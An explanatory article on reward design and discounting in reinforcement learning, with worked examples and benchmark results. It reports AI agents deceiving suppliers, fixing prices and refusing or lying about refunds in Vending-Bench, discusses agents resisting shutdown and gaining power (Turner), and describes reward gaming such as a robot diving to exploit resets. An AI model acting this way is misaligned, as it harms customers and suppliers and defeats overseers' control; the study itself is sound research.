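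Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *ProCredit* when they discounted later rewards. They trained agents of three sizes to complete tasks across several apps, such as changing some alarms and turning off others. The reward for each turn was the change in the share of the task's checks that passed, plus a reward for completing the whole task. Each result is an average over three training runs.

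| Model size (billions of parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 | 78.7% | 65.1% |

The discounted agents' runs were 9% shorter for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one than under a standard method that gives every turn in a run the same credit. The difference in completed tasks is small for the smallest model, whose three discounted runs varied by almost as much, but clearer for the two larger models.

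The success rate fell most, in relative terms, on hard tasks. For the middle model, discounting cut the average run on these tasks from 31 turns to 24, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. A γ of 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 turns, which is shorter than a typical run on hard tasks. The success rate fell by about 14 percentage points on medium tasks and almost 7 on easy ones.

The incentive to hurry explains some of this, but probably not all. At γ = 0.95, finishing seven turns sooner makes a success worth about 1.43 times as much. An agent would therefore gain from the faster approach as long as its success rate fell by less than 30%, but on hard tasks it fell by half. The agent may have learned to finish early on easier tasks and then done the same on hard ones. The training also combined discounted credit for single turns with undiscounted credit for whole runs, so it wasn't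 a pure test of a discounted objective.

These results suggest that a mild discount can remove wasted steps with little loss of accuracy, while a strong one also removes steps the task needs. Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ only until accuracy begins to fall.

### Preferences that change with time

An advantage of exponential discounting is that an agent's preferences don't change just because time passes. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of reward at one step or 15 at the next. At γ = 0.9, the larger reward is worth 13.5 when the smaller one is available, so the agent waits. Ten steps earlier, both values are multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, so the agent still prefers the larger reward.

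Other discounting rules can reverse the preference. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, might weight a reward k steps away by 1/(1 + k).

| When the agent compares them | Value of the 10 units | Value of the 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps before the smaller reward | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| When the smaller reward is available | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

This agent plans to wait for the 15 units, but takes the 10 when it gets the chance. If it managed a lake, it might keep planning to conserve the fish later and never do it. An agent that could foresee this would have a reason to restrict its later choices or change how it discounts.

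Reversals can also arise when every objective uses exponential discounting. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Value today |
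|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that the combined agent maximises expected value, sticks to its plans, and is indifferent between two options whenever they score equally on every objective. If the objectives can have different discount factors, the agent's reward must depend on its history as well as on the current state and action. A designer who combined a production bonus discounted at 0.9 with a level reward discounted at 0.99 could face this problem.

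The solution is to add one number per objective to the state, to track how much the agent has already discounted that objective. After one step, the reward for play should count only 0.5/0.9, or 56%, as much relative to work as it did at the start. Playing is then worth 0.28 and working 0.3, so the agent works as planned.

However, this gives more and more weight to the most patient objective. After ten steps, play has only 0.3% of its original relative weight. If two people with these objectives shared a household robot, the less patient person would soon have almost no influence over it. Pitis therefore also suggests a compromise that gives up some consistency to be fairer to the people the agent serves later.

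### Steep discounting as a safety measure

Some people have proposed making AI systems impatient on purpose. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a post on an online forum, starts from the idea that deception is an investment, because the system has to work out a plan and hide it before it benefits. The post describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions and gets no value from anything after a fixed time. This AI would gain nothing from a deceptive plan that took longer than that, and it might even tell people about the plan if it were rewarded immediately for doing so. It would need a reliable clock that it couldn't tamper with, and the post suggests basing one on radioactive decay.

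Exponential discounting is a weaker version of this. At γ = 0.9, a reward 131 steps away has about a millionth of its full value, so a plan that took that long would need a reward about a million times larger than an immediate alternative. But the discounted value never reaches zero, so an agent would still start such a plan if it didn't have to give up any other reward. The harvesting threshold applies here too. If the agent's resources would grow by more than 11.1% per step when invested, it would do better to keep investing them than to use them, even at γ = 0.9. Unlike discounting alone, a fixed end date would prevent this.

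Research on power-seeking supports the idea that patience matters. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. This can depend on γ. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down now or wait ten steps without reward and then move permanently to any of nine other states. Each of the ten final states, including shutdown, has a per-step reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

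The best of the nine other states has an average reward of 0.9, and the agent discounts it by ten steps. The chance that staying on is better is therefore 0.9 × γ¹⁰, which is 81% at γ = 0.99, 31% at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.1% at γ = 0.5. These figures show that options matter less to an agent that barely values the future, though they aren't forecasts, because real designers don't choose rewards at random.

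The size of the incentive also depends on γ. The agent with a level reward and 100 units in stock would lose 10,000 in discounted reward from a permanent shutdown at γ = 0.99, but only 200 at γ = 0.5. It would still resist at γ = 0.5 if resisting reduced its discounted reward by less than 200, so steep discounting makes resistance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

One objection is that limiting an agent's horizon would not limit the horizon of the AI systems it writes. An impatient agent cares only about what such a system does within the agent's own horizon. A system with long-term goals might do the most useful work in the first five minutes, and the agent would have no reason to worry about what the system did afterwards.

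An impatient agent also neglects harm that arrives late. It would empty the lake, or dump chemicals that take a year to reach the water supply, even if its reward function fully penalised the damage when it occurred. A heavier penalty for the damage helps only if it is large enough to cancel the discount. The designer could instead penalise the dumping as it happens, but would have to anticipate it. Steep discounting protects against long-term plans by making the agent indifferent to long-term consequences, and people usually want a capable system to take some of those into account.

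Finally, training with a low γ doesn't guarantee that a system will have short-term goals, since different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Turner describes a possible future in which agents rewarded for completing tasks learn to value staying alive and gaining resources, because these helped them do well in training. An agent could acquire such goals under a low γ if pursuing them earned reward quickly, and could pursue them over much longer periods once it had the chance.

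## Maximising the average reward per step

However close γ is to 1, a discounted agent will refuse to wait for a larger reward if the delay is long enough. The alternative is to drop γ and maximise the average reward per step over the long run:

ρ = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h]

E stands for the expected value. Every step has the same weight, so what happens in any limited stretch of time makes no difference to the average. The two policies for the slot have these averages:

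| Reward | Build once and keep | Build, dismantle, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gross flow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Net change | 0 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 0.5 |

Maximising the average reward per step doesn't fix a gross-flow reward. A policy that builds the unit once and keeps it averages zero, because it receives a single reward over an endless run. Under a net-change reward, every policy averages zero, including never building. The average net change is the stock's long-run growth rate, which must be zero when the slot can hold only one unit.

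With a level reward, a factory whose stock settles at 120 units has a higher average reward than one whose stock settles at 100, however long the larger stock takes to build up. In the lake example, the agent maximises its average reward by taking the largest sustainable catch, 50 fish per step.

### Relative value

One step never changes a long-run average, so an agent needs something else to choose its next action. It can use the relative value of a state, which is the total by which its rewards from that state on exceed the average:

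v(s) = E[(R₁ − ρ) + (R₂ − ρ) + (R₃ − ρ) + …]

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. The agent cycles from A to B to C and back to A. It receives a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the other steps, so its average reward is 1 per step. Starting from A, the running total of rewards minus the average is 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on. This total does not converge, so we take the value of A to be the average of the running totals, which is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. A has a higher value than B because the agent reaches the next reward sooner from A.

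The Bellman equation links the relative value of an action to that of the states it leads to. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, write it as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the relative value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability p, and assumes the agent takes the best action a′ in each. The equation subtracts ρ because the agent could on average have earned that much in the time the step takes. The discounted version multiplies the sum by γ instead of subtracting ρ. The equation fixes ρ exactly but Q only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every Q value leaves the equation true.

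### Two loops

Suppose an agent stands at a crossroads. Loop A gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the crossroads in one step. Reaching loop B takes ten steps with no reward, but the agent then receives 1.2 per step forever.

The best average is 1.2. An agent already in loop B earns exactly the average, so its relative value is 0. Each unpaid step of the walk falls short of the average by 1.2, so the crossroads has a relative value of −12, and the state one step along the walk has −10.8. The Bellman equation then compares the two actions at the crossroads:

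- Take loop A once more: 1 − 1.2 − 12 = −12.2
- Set off for loop B: 0 − 1.2 − 10.8 = −12

Setting off is better by 0.2, which is what the agent loses each time it puts off leaving.

A discounted agent gets a return of 1/(1 − γ) from loop A and 1.2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) from loop B. Loop B is better only if γ¹⁰ > 1/1.2, so γ must be above about 0.982.

| γ | Return from loop A | Return from loop B |
|---|---|---|
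| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 108.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,188 |

Going to loop B is the best policy for every γ above 0.982. A policy that is optimal for every γ between some critical value and 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward.

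The critical value depends on the task. It would be about 0.998 if the walk took 100 steps, and about 0.9998 if it took 1,000. In a small grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher measured it at about 0.83.

### The argument against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting has a more fundamental problem than a badly chosen γ when it is combined with function approximation in a task that never ends. Function approximation means computing the policy with something like a neural network because the task has too many states to list in a table.

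Under discounting, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A table with a separate entry for each state can always represent such a policy. A network of limited size can't represent every policy, so it may be unable to represent an optimal one, and there may be no best policy among those it can represent. For example, one of them may be worth 10 from state X and 5 from state Y, while another is worth 6 from X and 9 from Y. Each is better in one state, so neither is better overall under this definition.

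To rank the two policies, we have to combine each one's state values into a single number by weighting the states. Weighting states by how likely the agent is to start in them gives a lot of influence to states that it may never see again. For an agent that runs forever, Naik and colleagues consider it more natural to weight each state by d(s), the fraction of time the agent spends there under the policy. With these weights, however, γ no longer affects which policy ranks higher.

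Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, set out the derivation line by line. Let V(s) be the discounted value of state s, and J the weighted average of these values. Each V(s) equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so

J = Σ d(s) × V(s) = Σ d(s) × [r(s) + γ × expected V(s′)] = ρ + γJ

The last step works because d describes the long run. If the chance of being in each state follows d now, it still follows d one step later, so averaging over the next state gives J again. Solving for J gives

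J = ρ/(1 − γ)

For any fixed γ, 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so J ranks policies exactly as the average reward does. In the three-state cycle at γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, and the three values average 10, or 1/(1 − 0.9).

Ordinary discounted algorithms may still fail to maximise the average reward. At γ = 0.9, a discounted agent at the crossroads values staying in loop A at 10 and going to B at 4.2, so it stays in A. When the values of the states are weighted by long-run visits, staying in A scores 10 and going to B scores 12, because the agent makes the unrewarded walk to B only once and the ten states along it get no weight. Standard algorithms look for the highest value from each state and don't account for how changing the policy changes the weights.

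The argument is a little narrower than the paper's title suggests. Weighting by starting states gives a proper objective at any γ, and Naik and colleagues accept that a fixed weighting could be useful in some applications. Their objection that it puts too much weight on the start is strong for a warehouse controller that runs for years, but much weaker for an agent that starts afresh on every task.

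### In defence of discounting

Dewanto and Gallagher recommend the average for tasks in which the agent keeps returning to every state, but they also explain why discounting remains popular. Discounting makes learning more stable and works whatever the structure of the task. A robot that can break beyond repair has one long-run average if it breaks and another if it doesn't, and simple average-reward methods that keep a single estimate of ρ can't represent both.

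Average-reward algorithms typically have a guarantee only if the agent can get from every state to every other, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. Adding a record of the past to the state can destroy this property. For example, if the reward depends on everything the agent has ever made, the state must include a running count, and the agent can never return to a lower count.

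Kazemi and colleagues found a way to avoid the problem for rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can break, such as a requirement that the agent eventually does something. Their method also lets the designer give such a rule priority over reward, so that the agent maximises its average reward only among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule.

Discounting also keeps early rewards in the calculation, which the average doesn't.

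### Losses that the average ignores

An agent that goes to loop B has an average of 1.2, even if it first throws away a million units of reward or stays in loop A for a billion steps. In the slot, with a level reward, an agent could build and dismantle a unit a thousand times before keeping it, and its average would still be 1.

To break ties among the policies with the highest average, the agent can pick the one with the highest relative value from its current state. This also separates the policies under the net-change reward in the slot example, where every policy had an average of zero. Starting from an empty slot, the relative value is 1 for building and keeping, 0.5 for the loop and 0 for never building.

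Some ties remain even then. A reward of 2 now and a reward of 1 on each of the next two steps give the same total, so relative value doesn't separate them. In 1969 Veinott defined a series of ever stricter criteria, starting with the average and relative value, and showed that the strictest of them picks out exactly the Blackwell optimal policies. The reason for this order is that the discounted return splits into parts:

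V(s) = ρ/(1 − γ) + v(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

For loop B at γ = 0.99, the three parts sum to 120 − 12 + 0.5 = 108.5. As γ approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays the same, so any difference in average reward eventually outweighs a difference in the second part.

Tie-breaking therefore doesn't stop an agent that puts the average first from accepting any finite loss in exchange for any permanent gain in reward per step. The agent would give up a million units of reward to earn an extra 0.001 per step, although it would need a billion steps to recover the loss. No real system runs forever, so a designer who uses the average has to check that the system will run long enough to recover such losses.

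### Reward centering

The same split explains why learning gets harder as γ approaches 1. The term ρ/(1 − γ) is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but an algorithm still has to learn it separately for each state and action. At γ = 0.999 it is a thousand times the average reward, and small errors in it can hide the differences in value between actions.

Reward centering removes most of this shared part by subtracting a running estimate of the average from every reward. In their paper on the method, Naik and colleagues tested it on a queueing task. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the typical size of the values that Q-learning had learned by the end of training:

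| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

The first three values in the middle column imply an average reward of roughly 2.4 to 2.7. At γ = 0.999 the values should then have reached about 2,700, so the ordinary learner's values were probably only about halfway there when training stopped. Unlike the learner with centering, it performed worse at high γ.

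Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran larger tests of centering in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They used four common algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Centering raised the average reward, measured relative to a random policy, by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC figure comes almost entirely from one swimming task, and SAC's average gain on the other 14 tasks is about 7%. Performance still fell at high γ in these larger tasks, though less sharply than without centering.

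Centering also protects learning against a constant added to every reward, which shouldn't matter in a task that never ends. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward and didn't use centering, three of the four algorithms did worse than a random policy on a humanoid robot.

In a task that ends, subtracting the average reward can do harm for the same reason that adding a constant can. For example, it would cancel a penalty of 1 per step, leaving the agent no reason to hurry.

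### Tasks that end

The average also needs adjusting for tasks that end. If an agent earned nothing forever after finishing, every policy would average zero reward per step. The usual solution is to treat the end as a step back to the start, called a reset, and to keep counting.

Maximising the average reward per step can favour different behaviour from maximising the total reward per episode. Suppose one way of doing a task earns a reward of 10 in 20 steps and another earns 15 in 50 steps. The slower way has the higher total per episode, but the faster way earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.3.

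It can also favour behaviour that fails. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with a version of SAC adapted to tasks that never end. Hopper earns 1 for every step on which it doesn't fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for large movements. After a fall, the simulator stands it up again at once. In most runs, the adapted algorithm reached a higher average reward than ordinary SAC. But the robot collected less than 1,000 between resets, when standing still for a normal episode would earn it about 1,000. It had learned to dive forward, fall over and be stood up again, because diving is faster than hopping.

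When a fall ends the episode, the reward of 1 per step gives the robot a reason to stay upright. In a task that continues after falls, the same reward adds nearly 1 to every policy's average, so it no longer discourages falling. As in the slot example, the agent gains reward by ruining a good state, but here the simulator restores that state.

Farrahi and Mahmood dropped the constant reward and charged 500 for each reset, after which the adapted algorithm did as well as ordinary SAC. With a reset cost of c and an average of n steps between resets, the average reward falls by c/n. Some invented numbers show what happens when the cost is too low or too high:

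| Way of moving | Reward per step before the cost | Steps between falls | Average at c = 10 | Average at c = 500 | Average at c = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive and fall | 6 | 50 | 5.80 | −4.00 | −34.00 |
| Run fast | 5 | 1,000 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Walk carefully | 4 | never falls | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When the penalty for a fall is 10, the agent dives, and when it is 2,000, the agent won't risk running. If a fall has a real cost, such as repairs, the designer should set the penalty to that amount. The objective already accounts for time spent on a reset, since a reset that takes 100 steps loses the agent 100ρ. Simulated resets usually take no time, which is one reason the agent loses so little reward by falling in these experiments.

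Wan and colleagues applied a low penalty of 10 per reset across several robots. They compared agents trained in the endless task with agents trained only to maximise reward up to the next reset. The agents trained in the endless task usually earned more per step and fell more often. With SAC on the humanoid, for example, the average was 8.01 instead of 6.16, and the robot fell 164 times in 10,000 steps instead of once or twice. Those falls reduced its reward by only 0.16 per step, far less than it gained.

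They then compared a reset cost of 1 with a cost of 100. The rewards in this table leave out the cost itself:

| Algorithm and robot | Reward per step, cost 1 → 100 | Falls in 10,000 steps, cost 1 → 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid | 7.64 → 7.61 | 215 → 2 |
| TD3, humanoid | 6.21 → 7.78 | 275 → 6 |
| PPO, four-legged "Ant" | 2.34 → 4.08 | 205 → 6 |
| DDPG, four-legged "Ant" | 7.13 → 4.60 | 21 → 29 |

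If the agents had found the best policies, a higher reset cost could never have raised their reward before subtracting that cost. The increases in the second and third rows must therefore come from better learning. In the last row, the higher cost made learning worse, since the robot earned less reward and still fell at least as often. The reset cost affects both the agent's incentives and its training, and the best value for one may not suit the other.

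Hisaki and Ono's algorithm, RVI-SAC, sets the penalty for falling automatically. The designer limits how often the robot may fall, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to keep to that limit. Hisaki and Ono also tested fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the Ant robot, and 10 worked best.

RVI-SAC maximises the average reward directly, without a γ. Over ten runs on each of six robot tasks, it did at least as well as SAC with the best γ for that task, except on HalfCheetah, a running robot. SAC needed a γ of 0.999 for swimming but did better at 0.99 on the other tasks. Hisaki and Ono also gave SAC the adjustable penalty, to check that it wasn't responsible for the advantage, and RVI-SAC still did better on Ant.

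### Learning without timed resets

Many simulated tasks also reset the agent after a fixed number of steps, even if nothing has gone wrong. A system that runs continuously doesn't get these resets, and removing them exposes problems with both rewards and learning.

Farrahi and Mahmood found a problem with the standard reward for Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target. They wanted the target to move to a new place whenever the arm reached it, but then reaching it would increase the distance and lower the reward, so the arm could get the best average by hovering just short of the target forever. This is the hoarding problem of a level reward, with closeness as the stock. They instead gave a reward of 100 for each successful reach. That reward is a gross flow, which does no harm here because each reach is the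 work they want done.

With this reward, the arm learned well when its position was reset every 50 steps. In most of ten runs without the timed resets, it learned much more slowly or not at all. It often stayed still or got stuck at a joint limit. The resets had moved it to new positions, where it was more likely to touch a target by chance.

Wan and colleagues found the same weakness in other tasks. A humanoid robot that was supposed to stand up got stuck in poor positions for long periods. A swimming robot had a different problem. The angle of its front segment drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, and the algorithm treated every new angle as an unfamiliar situation. Measuring the angle within a single turn improved the performance of three algorithms several times over.

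Farrahi and Mahmood recovered the lost performance on the simulated arm by making the agent act more randomly whenever its average reward stopped rising. The method also worked on a real robot arm, though they ran that test only once. Layer normalisation, which stabilises the network's value estimates, worked equally well in simulation but led to emergency stops on the real arm.

### Sustained rates and accumulated production in Factorio

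In the computer game Factorio, players mine raw materials and build automated factories. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game into a benchmark for language models, with one kind of score for a production rate and another for accumulated production.

In "lab-play", the model gets the parts it needs and has to build a production line for a given item. After each of its 128 steps, the benchmark measures the line's output over 60 seconds of game time. The model succeeds if the line beats a target, which for solid items is 16. In "open-play", the model starts on an empty map with the instruction to build the largest factory possible, and its score after 5,000 steps is

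the sum over all items of value × (amount produced − amount consumed)

Subtracting consumption prevents double counting, since a model that turns iron plates into gears gets credit only for the value it has added.

The two scores can rank factories differently. Suppose one factory takes 100 steps to build and then makes 10 units per step, while another takes 1,000 steps to build and then makes 12. The second has the higher rate, but over 5,000 steps the first makes 49,000 units and the second 48,000. The time spent building reduces accumulated production but doesn't affect a rate measured afterwards, just as the walk to loop B doesn't affect the long-run average. Over 10,000 steps, the second factory scores higher on both.

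Open-play also gives credit for items made by hand, so a model can raise its score without building a factory. Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. Both it and DeepSeek-V3 could build simple automated lines in lab-play but rarely tried to in open-play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent resources on research, which lowers the score at first, and unlocked electric drills after about 3,000 steps. Its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000, the highest of the six models. These models are now old and none was trained on either score, so the results show how well they planned, not what an agent would learn from training on each score.

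The lab-play test is also only a rough measure of a sustained rate. A line that would run out of coal after two minutes can still pass a 60-second check. The model needs to beat the target only once, and Hopkins and colleagues report that models often broke working lines later while trying to fix them.

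## Scoring only the final total

Factorio's open-play mode scores agents only on their total after 5,000 steps. An agent scored this way benefits from anything that raises the total by the deadline, but not from anything the total leaves out or anything that happens later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's research unlocked electric drills after about 3,000 steps, which left about 2,000 steps for the drills to make up for what the research had used. With 50 steps left, the same research would probably have lowered the score, however long the factory ran afterwards.

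The lake from the section on discounting shows the same problem. Suppose it starts with 1,000 fish, and the agent's score is the number it catches in ten steps, without discounting. The population grows fastest when 500 fish remain after a harvest, so the agent leaves 500 after each of the first nine harvests. Then it takes all 550 fish on the tenth. Its total is 1,450, compared with 950 if it had left 500 at the end. An agent can therefore empty the lake even if it gives every step up to the deadline the same weight.

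If the score is a stock, only what exists at the deadline counts. Without discounting, this score equals the starting stock plus the sum of all net changes. The agent has no incentive to make a unit last beyond the deadline. It may also gain by building units late. If a unit has a 90% chance of surviving each step, one built on the last step counts in full, while one built ten steps earlier counts for only 0.35 on average. An agent scored on the number of working fire extinguishers on inspection day could leave a building without any until the day before.

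Scoring the cumulative total at the end doesn't fix a gross-flow reward. Over 100 steps in the slot example, repeatedly building and dismantling a unit scores 50, while building one and keeping it scores 1.

### Cash or net worth

When the score is money, the designer has to decide whether unsold goods count. Suppose an agent can buy a batch of 100 units at $1 each, and 45 of them will sell at $2 before the deadline. Buying the batch would cost $100 and bring in $90, so an agent scored on cash alone would lose $10 and should not buy. If the score also counts stock valued at cost, the 55 unsold units add $55, so the agent would gain $45 and should buy.

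The value that the score puts on an unsold unit also determines how cautious the agent is when it can buy units one at a time and doesn't know how many will sell:

| Value of an unsold unit | Change in score from buying the batch | When one more unit is worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (cash only) | −$10.00 | Its chance of selling is above 50% |
| $0.50 | +$17.50 | Its chance of selling is above 33% |
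| $1 (cost) | +$45.00 | It has any chance of selling |
| $2 (selling price) | +$100.00 | Always, even if it will never sell |

Under the last rule, the agent can raise its score by $1 for every unit it buys on the final day. Valuing stock at cost is safer, but it doesn't discourage the agent from buying far too much, because unsold units don't lower its score.

The two rules also differ on clearance sales. On the last day, an agent scored only on cash gains by selling a leftover unit for 30 cents, even if the unit cost $1. If the score also counts unsold units at cost, the same sale lowers the score by 70 cents, so the agent keeps the unit.

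The better rule depends on what happens after the deadline. If the owner will scrap the machine and throw away the stock, cash is the right measure. If the business will continue and sell the leftovers next month, a cash score makes the agent too reluctant to restock.

A cash balance also leaves out debts. An agent that owes a customer a $3.50 refund has $3.50 more in the bank if it doesn't pay. Net worth is calculated after subtracting debts, so paying the refund wouldn't change a score based on net worth. A score based only on the value of cash and goods would still reward the agent for not paying.

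### Targets

Designers sometimes reward an agent only for reaching a certain total. This gives the agent no incentive to go past that total and encourages it to gamble when it is behind.

For example, suppose that at each step the agent can play safe and earn 1 for certain, or gamble for a 20% chance of 3. The gamble earns only 0.6 on average, so an agent that maximises its expected total always plays safe. But an agent that needs 3 more with one step left will gamble, because playing safe is certain to fail. The best choice depends on both how much the agent still needs and how many steps remain:

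| Still needed | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play safe (100% chance of success) | Play safe at least once (100%) |
| 2 | Gamble (20%) | Play safe twice (100%) |
| 3 | Gamble (20%) | Gamble, and again if the first one fails (36%) |
| 4 | Nothing works (0%) | Play safe once and gamble once (20%) |

An agent that needs 4 more to reach its target, but can't gain that much in its one remaining step, has no reason to do anything useful. Neither does an agent that has already reached the target. The second case can be an advantage, since an agent with enough has no incentive to hoard. But unlike a set point, a target doesn't penalise the agent for overshooting.

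### Keeping track of the running total

An agent that doesn't know its running total can't follow the strategy in the table. With one step left, the agent should play safe if it needs 1 and gamble if it needs 3, even though everything else about its situation is the same. The state must therefore include the running total and, if there is a fixed deadline, the time left.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general method for problems where the score depends on the final total. They call the running total of past rewards the agent's "stock", although it isn't a quantity of goods. For many objectives, adding this one number to the state is enough. The agent could instead remember its whole history, but learning a policy that depends on every past event can be infeasible.

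The number starts at a value c₀ chosen by the designer. After each reward it becomes

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

For a target of 3, the designer can set c₀ to −3, so that the agent succeeds if its later rewards bring the total up to zero. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 moves from −3 to −2 and needs 2 more. With γ = 0.9, it moves to −2/0.9, or about −2.22. It still needs 2 in the original units, but the next reward is multiplied by 0.9, so that reward must be about 2.22 to reach the target.

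Dividing by γ at every step keeps the following equation true, where Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards:

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ × (cₜ + Gₜ)

Since γᵗ is positive, the left side is at least zero exactly when cₜ + Gₜ is at least zero. The agent can therefore pursue the original target using only its current number and its future rewards.

The word "distributional" in the title refers to the second part of the method, in which the agent estimates the probability of each possible return from an action, not just the average. A 20% chance of 3 and a 60% chance of 1 have the same average, but only the first can help an agent that needs 3. A simple target doesn't strictly require this, because once the state includes the running total, a designer can give a reward of 1 at the end for success and use an ordinary algorithm. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that some other objectives do need the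 distributional version.

They also trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong, using the starting number to set its target score. A single trained agent could reach a range of scores, so the method lets a designer change an agent's target without retraining it. The agent still has an incentive to gamble, but the method makes it better at deciding when to gamble.

### A vending machine for a year

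In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

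The first version of the benchmark scored models on net worth, which included unsold products. The second counts only the final bank balance. Its prompt tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year" and that unrealised profits don't count. According to BusinessDay, the prompt used to test Claude Opus 4.6 also told the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

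Under this rule, a model nearing the deadline should stop ordering goods that probably won't sell in time and cut the price of whatever is left. It should also collect the coins from the machine, because customers' cash doesn't reach the bank until then. Keeping a customer happy adds nothing to the final total if that customer won't come back before the year ends.

There is little evidence on whether models respond to these incentives. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote notes with names such as "endgame_plan", so it was at least thinking about the end of the year. But we can't tell from the name what the plan was. The model also often left its machine mostly empty during the year, so an empty machine on the last day wouldn't show that it was running down its inventory on purpose.

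A better test would be to compare orders and stock in the last month with those in earlier months. If a model ran down its inventory, its bank balance would also tend to rise faster near the end, because it would keep selling after it stopped buying. Seasonal changes in demand could also make the balance rise faster, so the stock figures would be more useful than the balance.

### Balances and conduct in 2026

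The table combines earlier results with the newest ones, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances are averages over five or six runs in which the model operated alone. Some of the conduct comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
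|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, fixed prices, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Fixed prices, lied about paying refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
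| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied about paying refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below $7,343 | Fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | below $7,343 | Lied to a supplier, started price cartels |

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year. Even GPT-6 Astra earned only about a quarter of that.

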